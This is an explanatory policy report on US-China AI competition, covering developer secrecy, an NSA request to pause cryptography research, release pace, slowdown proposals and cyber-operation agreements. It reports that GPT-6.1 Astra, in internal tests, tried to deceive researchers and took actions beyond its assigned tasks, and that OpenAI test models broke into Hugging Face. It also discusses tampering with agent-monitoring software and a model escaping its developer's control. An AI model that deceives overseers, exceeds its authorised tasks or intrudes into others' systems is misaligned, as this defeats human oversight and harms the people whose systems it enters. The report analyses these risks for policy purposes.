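A developer can hide its work from foreign rivals while sharing it with regulators, or do the reverse. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by organisations from China or other countries where it does not offer its services, wherever the company operated. Anthropic argued that Beijing could force such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that they could distil Claude to build competing models. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the company would lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars because of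 the change.

Foreign rivalry best explains this decision, although some of the excluded customers were also commercial competitors. A company interested only in sales would have had little reason to turn away the rest. The ban did not increase secrecy toward American regulators or researchers, who kept the access they had before.

OpenAI's internal secrecy has more than one plausible cause. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had kept some of its technology on computers isolated from other networks, installed fingerprint checks and allowed staff to discuss certain projects only with colleagues cleared for them. It also reported that OpenAI sped up this work after DeepSeek released R1. But Meta was recruiting OpenAI's researchers that summer, and the same rules protect secrets from an American competitor. They also make it harder for employees to notice a safety problem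 in someone else's project.

Developers also keep some abilities from the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to give only trusted testers its strongest cyber capabilities at first. The model had reached what OpenAI calls a "critical" threshold. Anthropic had restricted Mythos for a similar reason. Safety best explains both decisions, since the limits also kept out American customers who would have paid for the full model. But the limits also prevent most outside researchers from studying the abilities that worry the developers most.

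### The NSA's request about cryptography

Anthropic's work on cryptography shows how quickly a company can move from openness to secrecy. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use at the time.

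The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The NSA made the request some weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher.

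VandeHei gives a similar account. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied.

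The NSA was responding to these reports when it denied that it was slowing AI, as Barrett (2026) notes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, and no text of the request is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency gave an instruction, made a suggestion or discussed something narrower.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They announced no pause and did not mention a request for one. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or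 the exact dates. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The danger of the findings explains this secrecy at least as well as rivalry with China does. The July attacks threatened nothing in use, but the later weaknesses affected cryptography that the internet depends on. Publishing the methods would have helped criminals everywhere, so the companies would have had reason to withhold them even if China had no AI industry. The risk of Chinese theft better explains why officials might have wanted the research itself to stop, because a thief could use unpublished results. Commercial rivalry explains little, since two competitors made the announcement together and neither gave the details that would have proved its model's skill.

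The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. Foreign governments, independent cryptographers and the public did not get the details. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

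The statement does not name the affected algorithms, so a bank cannot use it to decide which systems to replace first. On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice, while in a joint statement it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both may be true if the threat is serious but still distant, though outside experts cannot judge that without the findings.

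The public can still follow the main advice, which is to move to the newer encryption standards that NIST designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect those standards. Both have brought forward their own move to the standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is some evidence that they believe this. Independent cryptographers would normally want to check such a claim.

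The government also keeps secrets about unreleased models. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines them more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei does not name the models, and the NSA denies slowing AI. If VandeHei is right, the companies are less secretive towards the government than they appear, but the public cannot find out which models officials rejected or whether the officials had good reasons.

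### How quickly developers release models

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) calls this "breakneck speed" and reports that the company planned another major model for October. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 in about two months, and Z.ai released three versions of GLM-5 between June and November.

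A company that releases models at short intervals may still be testing each one properly. It may be releasing small improvements more often, or several teams may be working on different models at once. The time a company spends testing each model, and whether that time is shrinking, would be better evidence of haste, but outsiders usually see only the release date.

American developers probably hurry more because of one another than because of China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. Suppose an American company has a capability of 1.5, another American company 1.4 and a Chinese company 0.7. With enmity between the teams (e) set at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and would choose the same level if the Chinese company left the race. The British and American tests found that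 Chinese models lag by enough to put their developers in roughly this position, while OpenAI and Anthropic release competing models within weeks or months of each other.

Enmity may be lower between two American companies than between two states. If enmity (e) were 0.2, the leader in this example would choose a safety level of 0.5. But commercial pressure is also strong. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in record amounts. They had to convince investors that they were growing fast, which gave them reason to release models quickly, and governments that their models were safe, which gave them reason to avoid a public failure.

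### China as an argument against slowing down

In September 2026 the leaders of the largest American developers said they wanted to slow down. In *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force'*, Ma (2026) writes that this began with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a plan to slow development. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with him, and Altman said the companies might be close to a pact.

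On 19 September President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, comparing them to politically driven "hoaxes". He promised not to hinder the industry and announced that he would form an "AI Force". He wrote that the United States was leading China and the rest of the world, and added, "I intend to keep it that way!" Lee notes that opponents of a voluntary slowdown also feared its effect on competition with China.

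China was only one of Trump's arguments. He also predicted that AI could make up as much as 25% of the American economy, and he dismissed the backlash against data centres, a leading issue in the midterm elections. He would have had economic and electoral reasons to support the industry even without a foreign rival. Concern about China probably made his position easier to defend, but the announcement is weak evidence that this concern determined the policy.

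Trump suggested that the new body would first watch for bad behaviour, not speed up AI. He thought the existing courts could deal with such behaviour. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of what he now called the "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force's job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead and to protect Americans' interests. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency.

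The administration publicly refused to slow the industry but, according to VandeHei, privately held back particular models. Rivalry with China could explain both policies, since a government that wants to stay ahead also wants to keep dangerous discoveries from being stolen. There is no public evidence that AI Force itself made any company release a model sooner. By the time Trump appointed Clayton, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to largely police themselves.

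*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the argument that a state must race because its rival will. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper argues that these supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the risks of speed, and that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. For example, officials in Beijing could cite Trump's promise to keep ahead of China as a reason to hurry.

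American law may be another obstacle to slowing down. On 18 September, a group of subscribers sued the companies, alleging that an agreement to slow development broke antitrust law and reduced the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The complaint does not concern China, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against an agreement with competitors.

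### Decisions to hold back

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that rivalry does not always make developers hasty. Gangwar, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards.

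OpenAI held the model back despite competition and its own plans to release it. Safety best explains the decision, though the company also had commercial reasons for it. Customers would not want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and a scandal would have come at a bad time because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares.

The case is weaker evidence about the pace of research. A company that shelves a model keeps its weights, and can learn from the failure or use the model internally under closer supervision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only a month or so longer for a new Astra model. A company could be cautious about releases while training its next model as fast as possible, and outsiders would not see the training.

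OpenAI has also proposed limits on capability. The Next Web reported that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The two men proposed perplexity as the measure, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A developer could keep its model's text prediction just inside the limit and then make the model far more capable by training it on tasks.

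OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were acting for safety. Their proposals would restrict them if adopted, because a limit binds the leading companies first and they are among the leaders. But an agreement between leading companies could also protect them from competition, which is one reason such agreements are suspect under antitrust law. As of early December the companies had only exchanged proposals, so it was still unknown whether they would accept a limit that delayed a profitable model.

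The race models suggest that sharing measurements without agreeing on a limit could do harm. If two companies learn that they are almost level, each has more reason to cut corners on safety. They would gain much less by doing so if each trusted the other to keep to a limit. The limit would not bind Chinese developers, but they are several months behind and would have to catch up first. The objection that a pause would let foreign developers get ahead is therefore weaker against a short pause than against one that lasts longer than the American lead.

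### Could better security reduce haste?

If a developer's precautions depend on its lead, protecting its weights from theft should let it be more careful. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and wants two months to test a new model. If it believes its weights are secure, it can finish the tests and still be four months ahead. If it expects a foreign service to steal them soon after training, it has a reason to hurry, because the thief could be using the model before the tests are done.

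Preventing theft might also restrain the rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. In those cases, keeping it from catching up through theft would make both sides safer.

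Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state that thinks defeat would be intolerable may gamble on an untested system if it has no other way to catch up. Whether American security would calm or alarm China therefore depends partly on what Chinese leaders expect the United States to do with its lead.

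Security against China also does little to reduce competition among American companies. If the second-placed company is American and a few weeks behind, locking out foreign hackers does not give the leader two months for testing. Keeping methods secret from domestic competitors might, but American companies also learn from one another's published research and hire one another's staff. Stopping that would slow work on safety as well as capability.

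The main objection to tighter security is that it removes outside scrutiny. Outside researchers cannot test a model they have no access to or check a discovery whose method is secret. A developer can also use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. With its lead better protected, a developer could be careful with less risk of falling behind, but it would also be under less pressure to be careful.

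Letting in selected outsiders would partly answer this objection. Amodei's September plan commits Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access to the company, at the same level as employees. They could examine models before release and see whether commercial deadlines were cutting tests short, without giving anything to foreign rivals. Each evaluator would be another person a spy could recruit, although most tests require only a model's answers, not its weights. The arrangement would protect the public only if evaluators could report serious problems to someone with the power to act on them, even against the company's wishes.

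## Agreements to limit cyber operations against AI

Outside evaluators can check how careful a company is, but they cannot stop a foreign government from breaking into it. A commitment not to do so has to come from that government. In 2015, the United States and China promised not to hack each other's companies for commercial secrets, and in 2026 they started discussing what to do about AI incidents.

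### The 2015 undertaking

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2015, he and President Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property," including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give its companies a competitive advantage. Both governments included the promise in their written summaries of the summit's results. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline for disputes over those requests.

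The promise did not bar theft for military or intelligence purposes, which the United States wanted to remain free to commit. Earlier that year, American officials had discovered that hackers, whom they linked to China, had taken background records on about 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office. That theft would not have broken the promise, because it served Chinese intelligence and not Chinese companies. The promise also left out sabotage, set no penalties and gave neither side inspection rights. The word "knowingly" allowed a government to say that a contractor had acted without its knowledge.

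In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that intrusions by groups it suspected were based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. It had examined 262 intrusions by 72 such groups. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot explain all of it.

American pressure may explain more of the fall in Chinese hacking. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the summer of 2015 officials told reporters that the government was preparing sanctions. FireEye saw the steepest fall that summer. Xi also had his own reasons to rein in military hackers. He was reorganising the armed forces and campaigning against corruption, and some of the hackers may have been stealing for companies on the side.

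A less reassuring explanation is that the work moved to the MSS and its contractors, who were better at hiding it. FireEye could count only detected intrusions, so better concealment and real restraint would both lower its count. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions at American technology and drug companies starting the day after the pledge.

By 2018 American officials said openly that China had broken its promise. In December that year, prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies in a campaign that, according to the prosecutors, involved the MSS. Britain also accused parts of the Chinese government of breaking a separate 2015 agreement between Britain and China. China denied the accusations. No court has tested the evidence against the two men. The Trump administration was also in a trade war with China by then, which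 gave it a reason to publicise such cases.

The threat of punishment probably had more effect than the promise, although the promise gave Chinese leaders a rule to impose on their own hackers. Together they may have reduced theft, or at least visible theft, for two or three years. That would be a long time in AI, where the British and American tests found leading Chinese open-weight models to be only months behind.

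### What the governments wrote down in 2026

Official US-China talks about AI began in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, calls that meeting a "cautious but meaningful step", while Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* concedes that it had no significant results. Later that year, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Asialink, this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate.

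Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). The two governments held their first AI talks under Trump shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that economic officials meeting that weekend also discussed a channel for AI concerns.

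According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and had agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, says that the leaders agreed to use their AI dialogue mechanisms well and jointly prevent misuse of AI, but he does not mention the incident channel.

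In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It records no reply from Trump on AI and mentions neither guardrails nor the channel. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two men as further apart than Trump's remark suggested.

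The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said this applied to "any military decisions", then spoke only of "major" military actions.

| Point | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|
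| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Written fact sheet, September | White House |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written fact sheet, September | White House |
| Jointly preventing misuse of AI | Briefing to reporters, September | Wang Yi |
| Keeping AI under human control | Written account of Xi's remarks, November | Xinhua |
| "Joint guardrails" | Remarks, November | Trump |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions | Television interview, November | Bessent |

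None of these points covers the theft or sabotage of AI systems. Asia Times had expected the protection of intellectual property to be high on the September agenda, but the fact sheet's passage on AI does not mention it. "Misuse" might include hacking with an AI model, but it probably does not cover stealing one.

The understanding Bessent described would not rule out cyber operations against AI, even if both sides kept to it. It concerns who makes a decision, so a human officer could still order hackers to corrupt a rival's training run. It also may not cover break-ins by the MSS, a civilian service, because these are not obviously "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

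Distrust may keep the dialogue from going further. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, points to American restrictions on Chinese technology. It also cites a Chinese government database that listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gave them another opportunity to reach a written agreement.

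### When an accident looks like an attack

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Hugging Face is based in New York, so the two companies could work out what had happened without involving a rival government.

Suppose the models had entered Shanghai AI Laboratory instead. Its staff would have seen an intruder arriving from American servers and working without a break. They might infer from the pace that an AI was doing the work, but they couldn't tell from it whether a person had sent the AI. Chinese officials would know that the NSA uses American companies' models and that state hackers can disguise an attack as a security test. Because the laboratory is backed by the state, they might well conclude that the United States had attacked them. This is the cybersecurity dilemma with the added complication that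 the intruder's owner may not have intended any intrusion.

An incident channel would let American officials explain before China responded, but an explanation alone would not be worth much. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 20% chance that the intrusion was an accident. They expect the Americans to claim an accident whenever there has been one, and also after 90% of deliberate attacks. Once the Americans make the claim, the chance of an accident is

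0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.22, or 22%.

Now suppose the Americans also reveal every system the model entered, including ones the Chinese had not found, and the flaw it used to get in. A real attacker would rarely do this, because it would lose its access and could not use the flaw again. If the Americans would disclose this much after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, the chance of an accident rises to

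(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67, or 67%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why the channel would have to carry facts that are damaging to reveal, which are also the facts a government would most like to keep secret.

| What the other side needs to know | Who knows it | Why they might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has stopped, and whether any copies are still running | The developer's country | The developer may not be sure, and a wrong answer would look like a lie |
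| Which model it was and what instructions it had | The developer's country | The answer may reveal an unreleased model's abilities |
| Which flaw and passwords it used | The developer's country | An intelligence agency may want to use the same flaw |
| What it copied and where the data is now | The developer's country | The data may be valuable, and admitting to it invites claims for damages |
| When the intrusion began and which systems it reached | The target's country | The answer shows what the defenders can and cannot see |
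| Whether it changed any training or safety software | The target's country | The answer may reveal what the laboratory was training |

The most urgent task is to stop the model, which the developer may be able to do within minutes once alerted. The target's government could therefore begin by sending a few internet addresses and times, which would reveal little about the laboratory. The developer's government could then confirm that it had found the source, have the developer stop the model, and promise to preserve the records. Instructions and stolen data could follow within a day. None of this would work if the developer hid the accident from its own government.

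*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. The channel also depends on both sides answering. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The memorandum might help if a government were considering a military response, but officers would still need the technical facts from a private company.

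### What existing UN rules cover

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. One is that a state should not carry out cyber operations that break international law and intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. Another protects the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. States should also not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, so a government should act if it learns that one of its companies' models is attacking a foreign hospital.

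The norms do not ban espionage. Stealing a model's weights would not breach the norm on critical infrastructure if the thief damaged nothing. Sabotage of a training run is harder to classify. Each state decides what counts as its critical infrastructure, and a cloud data centre that supports hospitals and banks qualifies more easily than a laboratory whose next model has no users yet. Governments could remove some of this doubt by declaring that the norm covers frontier training centres. They would still have to work out who was responsible for an attack, and the norms carry no penalties.

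### Rules the two countries could add

A ban on stealing weights would be the closest successor to the 2015 undertaking, but it could not depend on the purpose of the theft, as that undertaking did. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both companies and intelligence agencies, so a government could always say it had stolen the model for national security. A ban that ignored purpose would be clearer. If a company released a model built on stolen weights, the owner might recognise it, especially if the weights were public and the owner could compare them with its own. An agency that used a stolen model in secret would leave no such evidence. The NSA might refuse the rule because it would want to inspect a dangerous Chinese model. China would give up more, since American models are ahead. It would probably want the ban to exclude distillation, which it defended in July as a standard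 technique.

A narrower rule would forbid interference with safety systems, such as the software that monitors AI agents or shuts them down. Both countries would be in danger if a powerful model escaped its developer's control, so both have an interest in keeping those systems intact. A laboratory could detect tampering by comparing the software it is running with a protected copy, though this would not identify the culprit. But the same monitoring may also catch spies, who may have to alter the logs to stay hidden, so intelligence agencies on both sides would see the rule as a limit on ordinary espionage. Anyone who favours MAIM would also object to a broader ban on sabotaging AI projects, because MAIM depends on the threat of sabotage.

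A duty to report AI accidents would restrict intelligence agencies less than limits on their cyber operations. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. That September, countries adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other states. An AI accident may leave nothing for other countries to measure, so a government could hide it more easily. Other countries would usually learn of a failure to report only if the victim found the intrusion or an employee revealed it. A government might refuse to give notice because doing so would expose a company to lawsuits or reveal what an unreleased model could do. It might accept a duty to report only cases in which a model has entered another country's systems, since the victim could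 discover those anyway.

The two countries could also share the results of safety tests. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer left out a bad result for a closed model. A released model that behaved much worse than its reported results would be a warning sign. Governments have good reasons for caution, because a list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers, and detailed capability scores could make two closely matched rivals hurry. They could begin with models that both can already download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and agree on how to measure whether safeguards work. Neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model, and each could check the other's figures on its own computers.
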